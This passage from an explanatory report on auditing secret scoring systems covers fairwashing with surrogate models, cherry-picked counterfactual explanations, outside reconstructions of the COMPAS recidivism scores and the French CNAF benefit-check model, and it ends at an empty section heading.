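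Aïvodji and colleagues also looked for explanations for 2,634 individual women to whom the model had given an unfavourable prediction. For each woman, they found a rule list that matched her prediction and showed no gap among the people most similar to her. But these conditions are easy to meet, because a rule that gives everyone an unfavourable prediction satisfies both.

In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) extended the experiment to four datasets, four types of model and three types of surrogate. The table shows their results for surrogates that used logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability. Each surrogate was less than half as unfair as its model, and the agreement rates hold for all four fairness measures they tried.

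| Prediction | Groups compared | Gap in the model's positive predictions | Surrogate's agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Women and men | 16–17 points | Above 92% |
| Customer will open a bank deposit | Ages 30–60 and all others | 9–10 points | Above 96% |
| Offender will reoffend | African-American and white | 24–28 points | Above 81% |
| Customer will default on a credit card | Women and men | 2–3 points | Above 90% |

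The credit-card result is the closest to a lender's model, but it provides little evidence about fairwashing because there was hardly any gap to hide. High agreement is also easy to reach when most people receive the same prediction. If a model accepts 5% of applicants, a surrogate that predicts rejection for everyone agrees with it 95% of the time and has no gap.

The surrogates had similar agreement rates and gaps on people whose data was not used to fit them, so an auditor who waits for agreement to drop on a second sample would miss most of the misleading surrogates. In many cases, the effect also carried over to other models. One surrogate for a neural network that predicted income agreed with that network 95% of the time, and with three other types of model 93% to 95% of the time. This is not very surprising, because all four models had learned from the same data and were about equally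 accurate.

Auditors could not detect these surrogates from agreement alone, so Aïvodji and colleagues suggest calculating the range of gaps among all surrogates that reach a given agreement rate. If even the fairest-looking surrogate has a gap close to the model's, an operator cannot use one to make the model look much fairer than it is. The range was wider for income than for reoffending, which fits the higher agreement rates of the misleading income surrogates.

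A simpler check is to calculate the model's gap directly from its decisions and compare it with the surrogate's gap. This was possible in all these experiments because the model's decisions and each person's group were on file. An auditor can't do this if the operator discloses only the formula, or if the file does not record the group, as with New York applicants whose sex or ethnicity is missing.

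### Comparing errors between groups

In 2022, Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, in *Washing The Unwashable*, proposed a test based on subgroup fidelity. Let t be the share of the model's acceptances that the surrogate also accepts, and f the share of the model's refusals that the surrogate accepts. If the model accepts a share p of a group, the surrogate accepts t·p + f·(1 − p). When t and f are the same in both groups, subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives

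surrogate's gap = (t − f) × model's gap

With t at 0.95 and f at 0.05, a gap of 20 points in the model becomes 18 in the surrogate, even without manipulation. An imperfect surrogate with the same error rates in both groups always understates the gap. To shrink the gap much further and still agree with the model most of the time, a surrogate has to make different errors in the two groups, for example by accepting many people from the disadvantaged group whom the model refused.

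The test therefore compares the surrogate's error rates in the two groups. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and flags the surrogate if the divergence exceeds a threshold. The auditor needs the surrogate and the model's past decisions, but not access to the model itself.

For the lender, the formula "income above 30,000" accepts 100 of the 180 residents whom the model refuses, so f is 56% in the district and zero elsewhere. The test would flag this formula even if an auditor had fitted it in good faith.

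An honest surrogate can therefore fail the test, and a manipulated one can pass if the threshold is too high. Shamsabadi and colleagues simulated an operator who knows about the test and searches for a surrogate that looks fair and passes it. One model of reoffending had a gap of 21.4 points. With a threshold of 0.2, the operator could present a surrogate with no gap. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raised the smallest gap the operator could present to 10.7 points. But only slightly manipulated surrogates of the same type had an average divergence of 0.101, so the lower threshold would flag many of those too.

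The test also worked better on some data than on others. When decision trees explained a model of the reoffending data, halving the surrogate's gap made the divergence about four times as large. When they explained a model of the bank-deposit data, the average divergence was 0.035 with slight manipulation and 0.034 with strong manipulation. Surrogates fitted without manipulation also often looked fairer than their models. A failed test shows that the surrogate's errors fall unevenly, which an auditor needs to know, but not that anyone intended this.

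### Claims that detection is impossible

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a May 2026 survey by Popoola and Sheppard, draws more pessimistic conclusions, partly because it overstates earlier results. It lists the work of Shamsabadi and colleagues under "detection impossibility", although they present a detector. Their impossibility result is that an imperfect surrogate with equal error rates must understate the gap. The survey's introduction also credits Anders and colleagues with proving that no method in a broad class can reliably distinguish fair models from unfair ones, though a later passage correctly describes their work as specific constructions rather than a universal theorem. According to another passage, they proved that nobody can fix the problem without looking inside the model, but their own repair made explanations considerably more robust.

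Popoola and Sheppard also claim that any explanation method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs will give identical explanations for some fair model and some unfair model. They conclude that such methods are "structurally incapable" of certifying a fair decision process.

The proof is only a sketch, based on a hypothetical model that behaves fairly on the auditor's queries and unfairly on real applicants. An operator could build such a model if the auditor submits artificial cases that the system can recognise. This would not work against an auditor who analyses a genuine file of past decisions, because that file would contain the unfair decisions. The sketch also conflicts with the survey's definition of fairness, which compares the explanations that different groups receive. Under that definition, two models with the same explanation for every person must both pass or both fail.

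An auditor cannot confirm from a model's outputs alone which steps produced them. But it is much easier to show that a formula is wrong than to confirm it. For example, if the lender refuses even one resident with an income of 40,000, then "income above 30,000" is not its exact rule.

### Choosing among explanations of one decision

Instead of giving a formula, an operator may tell each refused applicant what would have changed the decision. This is called a counterfactual explanation, and the operator can usually choose among several true ones. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, imagine a loan applicant, Alice, who learns that she would have been accepted with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. The lender does not tell her that the model would also have accepted her if she had been a man.

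Hinns and colleagues define cherry-picking relative to a procedure fixed in advance, which specifies the permitted models, the methods for generating explanations and a rule for ranking those explanations. A provider cherry-picks if it gives any explanation other than the top-ranked one. The definition does not depend on motive, so a provider can cherry-pick through carelessness.

A provider can evade the definition by choosing the ranking rule after seeing the explanations. In one example, a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job earns €25,000. The model would accept a man of the same age with the same kind of job and an income of €28,000, or a 31-year-old woman with a permanent job and an income of €26,000. The explanation that changes her gender ranks first if the rule favors fewer changes, because it changes two facts instead of three. The other ranks first on a common measure of distance,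 with a distance of 1.025 compared with 1.044. Both ranking rules are reasonable, so the provider could defend whichever explanation it preferred.

The experiments used a random forest trained on the census data and a method that generates counterfactuals partly at random. The provider secretly avoided any explanation that would change a person's sex, relationship or marital status. What an auditor could detect depended on their access:

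| Auditor's access | Result |
|---|---|
| Full: the model, code, random seeds and stated ranking rule | If the provider claimed to rank by distance, rerunning the code for ten people exposed the cherry-picking. If it claimed to rank by number of changes, the first ten people revealed nothing and the first 100 revealed eight discrepancies. |
| Partial: for example, the code without the random seeds | In 25 of 100 comparisons, the provider's explanations needed fewer changes on average than unrestricted ones, so quality scores did not give the selection away. |
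| Explanations only | Detection is impossible without some restriction on the model, method or ranking rule. If the operator says that its model is linear, explanations that no linear model could produce reveal a false or incomplete account. |

These experiments covered one dataset and one family of methods, so the counts may not apply elsewhere. More fundamentally, an auditor who reruns the disclosed procedure cannot see other runs that the provider tried and discarded. Hinns and colleagues therefore trust rules that fix the procedure in advance more than detection afterwards.

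An auditor with query access can avoid the problem altogether by resubmitting Alice's application as a man's.

Symbolic regression gives an analyst similar freedom. Someone else may reproduce the published formula exactly without learning how many less favorable ones the analyst discarded.

### How readers respond

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether experts would recognize a misleading explanation. They built a bail-decision model that used race and gender, and made it a readable rule list so that people could also judge it directly. To explain the model, they then searched for another rule list that matched its decisions but left out race and gender. This second list mentioned factors that the experts considered relevant, such as earlier jail terms and failures to appear in court.

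The participants, who were experts in law and criminal justice, were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model if they saw the misleading explanation than if they saw the model itself. Lakkaraju and Bastani found that trust depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared. The experts were right to object to those inputs, but they couldn't tell from the explanation that the model used them. Legal knowledge helps a reader judge a stated rule, but not check that the model follows it. That takes data, and an auditor could have compared the two lists' results for each racial group.

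People may also trust an explanation more because it is short. Popoola and Sheppard describe earlier studies in which students considered simplified decision trees fairer than more complex explanations, even when the decisions were equally biased. If officials react the same way, a three-node formula could reassure them more than a 128-term one, regardless of which is closer to the model.

### Deception and honest error

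Deception and honest error can produce the same formula, such as the lender's "income above 30,000". To tell the two apart, an investigator would need records of the analyst's search for a formula, including the inputs they left out and the formulas they rejected.

The fairwashing studies show that deception is possible, but not how often it happens, because researchers produced all the misleading surrogates themselves from public data. The best guide to the risk of deception is therefore who fitted the formula. An operator facing a lawsuit has a motive to mislead and can look through many candidate formulas before disclosing one. If the operator supplied the formula, the auditor cannot rule out deception, no matter how closely the formula matches the model's decisions.

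An independent auditor has no such motive, so honest error is the likelier problem in a formula that the auditor fitted. Such errors may be common, because a search for short formulas tends to drop exceptions that affect few people. They will often make the model look fairer than it is. If the formula's error rates are equal across groups, it will show a smaller gap between them than the model produces, and if it leaves out an exception, it may show no gap at all.

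The cause of the error makes no difference to the people affected, and the auditor can find the error without knowing the cause. The auditor only has to compare acceptance rates in the lender's district, where the formula accepts 60% of residents and the model accepts 10%.

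## Audits that reconstructed secret scoring systems from outside

An auditor who has a model's decisions and the data behind them can easily compare a formula's results with the model's, but auditors of secret systems often have the decisions and only part of the data. The best-studied case is COMPAS, a set of scores that US courts and jails use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its owner, Northpointe (now equivant), keeps the calculation secret. Four groups have fitted formulas to COMPAS scores from the same Florida county, and they disagree about how the scores depend on age and race.

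### ProPublica's regression

The news organisation ProPublica made the scores public in 2016. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that reporters used Florida's open-records laws to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014. They kept the scores of the 11,757 people assessed before trial and matched them to public criminal records by name and date of birth. When they checked 400 cases, they found errors in 3.75%.

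COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and anything above 4 counts as medium or high risk. ProPublica fitted a logistic regression to 6,172 defendants to predict who would score above 4:

log-odds = −1.526 + 1.308·(under 25) − 1.356·(over 45) + 0.269·priors + 0.477·(Black) + 0.221·(female) − 0.311·(misdemeanour) + 0.686·(reoffended within two years)

Each term in brackets is 1 if it applies and 0 if not, and "priors" is the number of earlier offences. The full formula also has terms for smaller racial groups. ProPublica concluded that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, after adjusting for the other factors.

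That figure applies only to a man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no priors and does not reoffend. The formula gives him a 17.9% chance of a higher score if he is white and 25.9% if he is Black. If he has five priors, the chances are 45.5% and 57.3%, a relative difference of only 26%.

The regression cannot be the COMPAS rule, because it uses offences committed after the defendant was scored. Northpointe objected that the regressions were misspecified. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* replied that they were meant to reveal a link between race and high scores, not to predict who would reoffend. But the race term isolates race only if the other terms have the right functional form and no relevant input is missing. Northpointe had told the reporters that its formula included education and employment, according to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, but the county file contained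 neither.

ProPublica's best-known finding is that, among people who did not reoffend within two years, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had been scored as higher risk. This comparison does not depend on a fitted formula. It shows how the errors differed by race, but not which inputs caused them.

### The shape of the age effect

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, argue that ProPublica's conclusion about race rests on a wrong assumption about age. They started from the formula for the violence score in Northpointe's guide for practitioners:

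score = −w₁·age − w₂·(age at first arrest) + w₃·(history of violence) + w₄·(vocation and education) + w₅·(history of noncompliance)

The weights are secret. The last three inputs are subscales, which COMPAS calculates from a questionnaire. The formula produces a raw score, which COMPAS converts to the 1–10 scale by comparison with a local population.

In this formula, only the two age terms can lower the score. At any given age, the lowest score should therefore belong to someone whose first arrest is the current one and who has zero on every subscale. If the guide is right, the lowest scores at each age lie on a straight line. In the Florida data they lie on a curve, which Rudin and colleagues approximated with four straight pieces, using 92 people:

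| Age | Fall in the violence score per year of age |
|---|---|
| Up to 21.8 | 0.205 |
| 21.8 to 34.5 | 0.070 |
| 34.5 to 47.9 | 0.040 |
| Above 47.9 | 0.026 |

Missing inputs distort this method less than they distort a regression. If unemployment raises the score and young people are more often unemployed, a regression without employment data will attribute the effect of unemployment to age. This method relies on the people with the lowest scores, for whom the missing inputs should add nothing.

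But the method works only if the data include such a person at most ages. Rudin and colleagues could check this only in part, because they had eight of the nine questionnaire items on violence and three of the five on noncompliance, but none of the 12 on vocation and education. If hardly any 18-year-olds score zero on vocation and education, the curve will look too steep around that age.

ProPublica's regression sorted defendants into three age groups and treated everyone in a group as the same age. But on the fitted curve, the violence score falls by 0.92 between the ages of 18 and 24, all within the youngest group. The standard deviation of all violence scores is 0.86 in the data analysed in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth* (Stevenson and Slobogin, 2018). If the Black defendants under 25 were typically 20 and the white ones 23, the curve would put the 20-year-olds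 0.44 higher, and a regression that ignores the age difference would attribute this gap to race.

An earlier version of the reanalysis, *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018), misdescribed ProPublica's formula, saying that it assumed a straight-line age effect. The final version corrects this. Anyone could have spotted the mistake because ProPublica had published its regression, but a similar mistake about COMPAS, whose formula is secret, could go unnoticed for years.

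### How much race still explains

To test whether COMPAS scores depend on race, Rudin and colleagues subtracted their age curve from each score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race. Adding race reduced their best model's typical error from 0.521 to 0.506 for the general score and from 0.452 to 0.443 for the violence score. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

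Including race reduced the error only slightly, but it did so in all eight comparisons, and a small gain in accuracy can conceal a noticeable gap between groups. If two groups of equal size differ by a constant amount δ, ignoring the difference raises a model's mean squared error by δ²/4. For the general score, including race reduced the squared error by 0.521² − 0.506², or about 0.015, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.25 points. For a defendant under 33, a gap of that size is equivalent to being more than four years younger on the score's age curve.

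Such a gap would not prove that COMPAS uses race, since the missing answers about jobs, schooling and drugs could also produce it. Rudin and colleagues are right that an accurate surrogate that uses race is little proof that COMPAS does when a surrogate without race is almost as accurate. They mention a more informative approach by Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019), who looked among all models that approximate COMPAS well for those that rely most and least on race.

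Stevenson and Slobogin gave every year of age its own term. Separate terms can follow any curve, so this avoided the dispute about the shape of the age effect, though Rudin and colleagues fault them for using only linear models. In 4,020 cases, age alone explained 57% of the variation in the violence score, age and prior arrests explained 68%, and all seven factors tested explained 72%. Race added no more than 5 percentage points to what the other factors explained.

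The remaining 28% is a large gap for anyone who wants to present the fitted formula as the rule. Stevenson and Slobogin concede that employment might account for some of what they attribute to age, but argue that this makes little practical difference, because young people get much higher scores either way. That is a fair answer to the question of who gets high scores, but a young defendant who wants to know whether finding a job would lower the score needs to know which input the software uses.

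### What Northpointe's reply settled

Two Northpointe researchers, Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, answered the reanalysis in 2020. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) quotes them as calling the guide's equation a "clearly informal description" and saying that transformations of variables were beyond its scope. Rudin and colleagues infer from this that COMPAS probably transforms age. If so, outsiders with incomplete data had correctly shown that the software did not use the published formula.

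Northpointe also pointed out in its reply that COMPAS counts arrests, while Rudin and colleagues had counted criminal charges when they found that the scores depended only weakly on criminal history. When Rudin and colleagues repeated the analysis with arrests, the lowest general scores rose somewhat more clearly with criminal history. Their earlier result may therefore have come partly from counting charges instead of arrests.

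Even the number of inputs to COMPAS was disputed. Critics often wrote that it uses 137, the number of questionnaire items. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* states that the risk assessment has six inputs and that most of the items assess a person's needs. Rudin and colleagues count up to 26 items used in the violence score. These figures can be reconciled if equivant counts each subscale as one input.

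Northpointe's reply did not supply the missing data. Rudin and colleagues write that even with cleaner criminal records, they could not analyze the general score any further without the answers on vocation, education and substance abuse. Jackson and Mendoza note that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its variables and logic, but the people being scored do not.

Outsiders also cannot tell an odd rule from a typing error. One man in the Florida data had 22 arrests and 40 charges, including attempted robbery with a deadly weapon, but got the lowest possible violence score. Someone may have entered his record wrongly, or COMPAS may give such a record little weight. Rudin and colleagues also describe a prisoner who found an error on his COMPAS form after being refused parole. He could not get the decision changed because, without the formula, he could not show that the error had affected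 his score.

### Comparing the score with what happened

An auditor may also want to know whether a score gives an input more weight than real outcomes justify. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, fitted two readable models to the same people and inputs for this purpose. The mimic model predicts the secret score. The outcome model predicts what actually happened, such as whether a person reoffended. Both are sums of curves:

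prediction = h₀ + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + h₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

Here each h depends on one input or a pair of inputs, so an auditor can plot it. (The outcome model also converts the sum into a probability.) Because the parts add up, the auditor can subtract the outcome model's curve for age from the mimic's. Where the difference is positive, the score assigns more risk to that age than the outcomes indicate. Confidence intervals help separate real differences from noise. If a score is not proportional to risk, the method first rescales it so the two models are comparable.

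The method needs no queries, only a file of inputs, scores and outcomes. Tan, Caruana and colleagues first tried it on two systems about which they had some information. One was a formula that other researchers had proposed for predicting whether a person stopped by New York police had a weapon:

score = 3·(suspicious object) + 1·(sight or sound of criminal activity) + 1·(bulge in clothing)

They calculated this score for 126,457 stops, and the mimic recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1 and gave every other input a weight of zero. This was an easy test because the rule was a short sum and the file contained all its inputs.

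The other was a Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The file contained 16 inputs, and the police said the score used only eight of them. The mimic gave weight to those eight and none to the others, which included race and sex. This supported the police's account of their own system.

They then applied the method to COMPAS and to the grades that Lending Club, an online lender, gave its loans. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) of three kinds of mimic. The random forest can represent much more complicated rules, though it is not readable, so its error gives a rough idea of how closely a mimic could match the scores using the available inputs.

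| Score | Range | Weighted sum | Sum of curves, with pairs | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 1–10 | 2.11 | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| Lending Club | 2–36 | 3.27 | 2.52 | 2.48 |
| Chicago police | 0–500 | 17.4 | 16.5 | 14.0 |
| New York stops | 0–5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

An error of two points on the COMPAS scale can turn a 4 (low risk) into a 6 (medium risk). The random forest did no better than the readable models, so a more complicated formula would probably not have helped. Many more cases would probably not have helped either, since adding 3,000 people reduced the error only from 2.00 to 1.98, and a mimic trained on 1,000 people had an error of 2.1.

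### A test for missing inputs

Tan, Caruana and colleagues suspected that the file lacked important inputs and devised a test for this. Suppose COMPAS gives unemployed people higher scores, unemployed people reoffend more often, and the file does not record employment. The mimic and the outcome model will then tend to make errors about the same people, so their errors will be correlated. For COMPAS, the 95% confidence interval for this correlation was 0.10 to 0.13. The correlation was close to zero for the other three systems.

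The test can detect a missing input only if that input affects the score and helps predict the outcome. If a lender marked people down for something unrelated to repayment, the mimic would make errors but the outcome model would not, and the correlation would stay near zero. An auditor would particularly want to find such an input. The Lending Club data passed the test, yet even the random forest missed the grades by about 2.5 points, so passing does not show that the data were complete.

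The curves for COMPAS are hard to interpret because the mimic lacked some of COMPAS's inputs. The mimic assigned more risk to African American defendants and to women, and less to white defendants, than the outcomes indicated. Rudin and colleagues object that such curves may differ completely from COMPAS's real dependence on these inputs, because the mimic uses them to make up for the missing ones.

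The two studies have conflicting results for teenagers. The mimic assigns low risk to ages 18 and 19, while the curve that Rudin and colleagues fitted assigns the highest risk to the youngest defendants. Only 3% of the sample were between 18 and 20, which makes it harder to fit an accurate curve at those ages.

### Predicting as well as COMPAS

A simple formula can predict crime as well as COMPAS does without reproducing its scores. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that a linear predictor using only age and the number of previous convictions performed about as well as COMPAS. A version with seven inputs was right for 66.6% of defendants, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* (2019).

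equivant questioned whether Dressel and Farid had tested the two-input formula on separate data, and took the similar accuracy as confirmation that COMPAS works well. Neither side's argument shows that the two use the same rule. If one predictor is wrong about 33.4% of people and another about 34.6%, they might be wrong about almost the same people and agree in nearly 99% of cases. They might also be wrong about entirely different people, in which case they would agree in only 32%.

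Stevenson and Slobogin's result for age and prior arrests is better evidence of resemblance to COMPAS, because they fitted their model to the score itself. A court could treat Dressel and Farid's formula as a reason to replace COMPAS with something simpler, but a defendant could not use it to find out why COMPAS gave them an 8.

Official validation studies also compare scores with outcomes, so they too can find a tool accurate without revealing its formula. For example, *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* is a four-year study of the tool's accuracy and reliability at a New Mexico jail.

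### Samples and versions

Even an exact formula for the Florida scores would describe only the people in the file. Nearly all the work on COMPAS described here uses defendants from one county over two years. The 1–10 scale depends on the comparison population, so the same raw score may become a 4 in one place and a 5 in another. Northpointe pointed out in 2016 that ProPublica had not checked whether all the scores used the same comparison group.

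Errors in a shared dataset also spread to the studies that use it. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, reported an important mistake in the datasets ProPublica built to study reoffending within two years. By then, a growing number of researchers were using these datasets to test definitions of fairness.

The Lending Club data cover only loans that the company financed, so a mimic fitted to them can describe how Lending Club graded successful applicants, but not whom it refused. If the company had turned down everyone from one district, the data would contain no borrowers from there and no other sign of the rule.

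Operators also change their models. The developers of COMPAS, which dates from 1998, have revised it several times. Lending Club updates its models periodically, so a single mimic fitted to loans from 2007 to 2011 may blend several rules. Tan, Caruana and colleagues found that having a mortgage raised the risk of default more in 2007 and 2008, around the US housing crisis, than in later years. This difference was much weaker in the grades than in the defaults. The researchers suggest that the company may have updated its model cautiously and with a delay. To test that explanation, an outsider would need to know which version of the model graded each loan, which the public file does not show.

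## Scoring systems whose operators published the formula

Outsiders have argued for years about how COMPAS treats age because they had to infer the rule from its scores. Some operators publish the rule itself. On 15 January 2026 the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF), the French family-benefits agency, released the source code of a model that helps it decide which households to check. In March 2026 SCHUFA, a private German credit bureau, introduced a score that consumers can recompute. Both models are inherently simple, so the published rule describes the deployed model exactly, provided that the operator really uses it.

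The French release came during a lawsuit. In October 2024 the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to end CNAF's use of risk scores. La Quadrature du Net announced in *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) that ten more organisations had joined them.

### What the French model predicts

CNAF's local offices pay benefits to 13.8 million households. The amounts depend largely on what households declare about their income, work and family, so mistakes in these declarations lead to overpayments and underpayments. The agency's technical note, *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (CNAF, 2026), describes a logistic regression that estimates how likely a household is to have received an overpayment that totals at least €600 and lasts at least six months. CNAF says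 it chose this type of model because people can understand it.

CNAF uses a model with 17 variables for the months before March 2025 (October 2024 in five areas) and a model with 11 variables for the months since. The models changed because recipients of the RSA (a minimum income) and the prime d'activité (a top-up for low earnings) have to declare their income every quarter, and from that date the form has arrived already filled in with data from employers and social-security bodies. The final score covers 24 months and weights each model by the number of months it covers. In September 2026, 18 of the 24 months fell after the change in most of France, so the 11-variable model counted for three quarters of the score. It will count for the whole score from March 2027.

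CNAF fitted the models to 12,000 files that its staff had selected at random and checked. Of these, 18% contained the kind of overpayment CNAF was targeting. Random selection is a strength because a model trained on targeted checks learns mostly about people whom officials already suspected. The French employment agency, France Travail, trained an experimental model on the results of past checks. According to Clubic's *France Travail veut utiliser l'IA pour profiler des millions de demandeurs d'emploi*, the model's first version singled out people with the lowest incomes, and the agency then had to rebalance it.

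CNAF tested the 17-variable model between April and July 2025. Minutes of its ethics committee, *Séance du comité d'éthique sur les usages des données* (CNAF, 2025), report that the model beat its predecessor on both the share of selected files with a target overpayment and the average amount overpaid. The minutes give no figures, so readers can't tell whether the gain was large. The predecessor was probably easy to beat, because CNAF had built it on data from October 2015 to March 2017, before reforms of the prime d'activité and of housing benefit.

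The 11-variable model is harder to assess because its training data end in March 2023, before anyone received a pre-filled form. One of its strongest variables counts how often a household corrects the pre-filled income downwards. CNAF had to estimate the effect of these corrections by comparing what households had declared on blank forms with separate income records. Someone who misreads a payslip when filling in a blank form may differ from someone who deliberately changes a pre-filled figure, so the model is applied to out-of-distribution cases from its first day of use.

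### Calculating a score

The technical note lists an odds ratio for each situation a household can be in. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. To compare a household with the reference household, which has a ratio of 1 on every variable, one multiplies the ratios that apply:

odds = reference odds × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

These are some of the ratios:

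| Situation | 17-variable model | 11-variable model |
|---|---|---|
| Both partners work | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Partner without work | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Child over 19 in the household | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| A guardian manages the file | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Benefits of €200–1,400 a month | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Benefits above €1,400 a month | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Prime d'activité of €150–250 a month | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Income at least twice the minimum wage | 0.5 | 0.4 |
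| RSA entitlement changed at least twice in 24 months | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Repeated, unverified downward corrections of income | not used | 2.9 |

One example is a single parent who earns slightly less than the minimum wage, receives €900 a month in benefits, including €200 of prime d'activité, and has had their RSA entitlement change twice in two years. In the 11-variable model, their earnings have an odds ratio of 1 and their other characteristics multiply the odds by 1.8 × 2.0 × 1.8, so their odds are about 6.5 times those of the reference household. A couple who both work, earn more than twice the minimum wage and receive less than €200 in benefits have 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.32, times the reference household's odds. The single parent's odds are about 20 times the couple's.

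Turning odds into a probability also requires the model's constant, which the note's table of ratios leaves out. If the reference household had a 10% risk, the single parent's would be 42% and the couple's 3%. If the single parent also corrected the pre-filled income downwards on two forms, by more than €150 a month on average, and nobody verified the corrections, their risk would rise to 68%.

The same arithmetic exposes sharp steps. When a household's benefits rise from €1,399 to €1,401 a month, its odds go up by about 60%.

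Readers can also settle some factual disputes by checking the published variables. Clubic's *Oui, la CAF a ouvert son algorithme, mais la transparence s'arrête là* reports that receiving the RSA or the prime d'activité still raises a household's score. This is true of the 17-variable model, but the 11-variable model keeps the prime d'activité and drops the amount of RSA, so a steady RSA payment counts only as part of the household's total benefits.

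### Reading the coefficients

A hasty reader can misinterpret even an exact formula. In the 17-variable model, the child support variable gives households a ratio of 1.9 whether they declare some child support or none. Only households to which the question does not apply, 45% of the sample, get a ratio of 1. The variable therefore seems to pick out people who file quarterly income declarations, most of whom receive the RSA or the prime d'activité. The organisations suing CNAF quote the number correctly and cite it as discrimination based on family situation, but the variable's name probably misdescribes what it measures.

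A group with a ratio below 1 is not necessarily at low risk either. Among households that receive more than €525 a month in family allowances, mostly large families, 29% had a target overpayment, compared with 19% of households that receive none. The ratio for the first group is still 0.8 because it compares households that are alike on all the other variables. Large families usually receive more in total benefits, and the model raises their scores for that separately.

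Auditors cannot tell from the coefficients alone how the model treats a group. They have to run it on real households and count the results, but CNAF did not release the data it used to fit the coefficients. La Quadrature du Net criticises this omission. Publishing individual benefit files would create a privacy problem, but CNAF could publish the score distribution for each group without one.

### From a score to a check

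The code describes the decision rule, but the deployed system also includes the staff who decide whom to check. Every month CNAF scores all recipients, and local office staff receive lists of files ranked from highest to lowest score. Staff also use other information and plan their visits to save travel, so they can pass over a high-scoring household. They must also leave a minimum interval between score-based checks of the same household. CNAF planned to lengthen this interval from 12 or 18 months to 24 in March 2026.

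In 2024 the score led to 166,000 checks. CNAF stresses that this was less than 1% of its 31.5 million checks, but 92% of all checks were automatic comparisons with other organisations' data. The score accounted for 46% of on-site checks, which are the most intrusive kind because an inspector may visit the home and question neighbours. The model is designed to detect overpayments, most of which are not fraud, and about 7% of score-based checks ended in a finding of fraud.

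How much freedom staff really have matters in court, because European data-protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, the organisations' lawyer, in *Mémoire en réplique*, a brief of December 2025, cites figures that CNAF had supplied for the older model:

| Risk score | Households checked within 12 months |
|---|---|
| 0.6–0.7 | 28% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 54% |
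| 0.8–0.9 | 60% |
| 0.9–1.0 | 63% |

CNAF argues that the score cannot be deciding who is checked, because staff left 37% of the highest band unchecked. The lawyer replies that the chance of a check rises with the score, and that the table combines offices with different thresholds and several kinds of check. In *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d'un groupe de travail du comité d'éthique* (CNAF, 2025), the agency's own working group recorded that staff check almost all files in the top 1% of scores, which supports the lawyer. This is consistent with the 37% figure if well over 1% of households score above 0.9. The score therefore comes close to deciding whether a household at the very top of the list is checked, while human choice plays a larger part further down.

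### Effects on groups

Clubic gives CNAF's figures for 2024, when the older model was in use:

| Group | Share of recipient households | Share of score-based checks |
|---|---|---|
| RSA recipients | 13% | 51% |
| Single-parent families | 16% | 49% |
| Head of household unemployed | 10% | 22% |

The new model will probably not change this pattern much. CNAF told its ethics committee that the highest scores under the old and new models looked similar for most of the groups studied. Single-parent families made up 43% of the top 5% of scores in the old model, 43% in the new 17-variable model and 40% in the 11-variable one.

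No variable in the new model identifies single parents. Nearly all of these families (98%) fall into a broad reference category, which has a ratio of 1 and also includes people living alone. Single parents have high scores because they often have several other characteristics that raise the score, such as low and changing earnings.

CNAF's main defence is that these families receive more overpayments. In its random checks, 31% of single-parent files had a long overpayment, compared with 18% of all files, and single parents accounted for 27% of the long and large overpayments. That explains part of the gap, but their share of the top scores is still well above 27%. The model doesn't necessarily overstate their risk, since a group can account for 27% of all cases and still have many of the most predictable ones. The decisive test would be whether checks find overpayments less often among single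 parents than among other recipients with similar scores. If so, the model would be overestimating single parents' risk.

The working group also noted that the share of checked households that are single-parent families depends on how many households CNAF checks. If it checked the top 1%, or 138,000 households, about half would be single-parent families. If it checked the top 5%, or 690,000, the share would fall to between 40% and 43%. CNAF expects to check well beyond the top 1%, which the working group saw as a way to make the effects less concentrated. But checking the top 5% instead of the top 1% would raise the number of single-parent families checked from about 69,000 to between 276,000 and 297,000.

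CNAF also removed nationality, sex and address before selecting the variables, which its press kit, *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (CNAF, 2026), presents as a way to limit both direct and indirect discrimination. According to *Mémoire en observations*, a brief by Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh dated 30 January 2026, an internal study of October 2025 still found that households headed by someone from outside the European Union were over-represented among the new model's highest scores. An auditor with only the code could have confirmed that nationality was absent but could not have found this over-representation.

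### The choice of target

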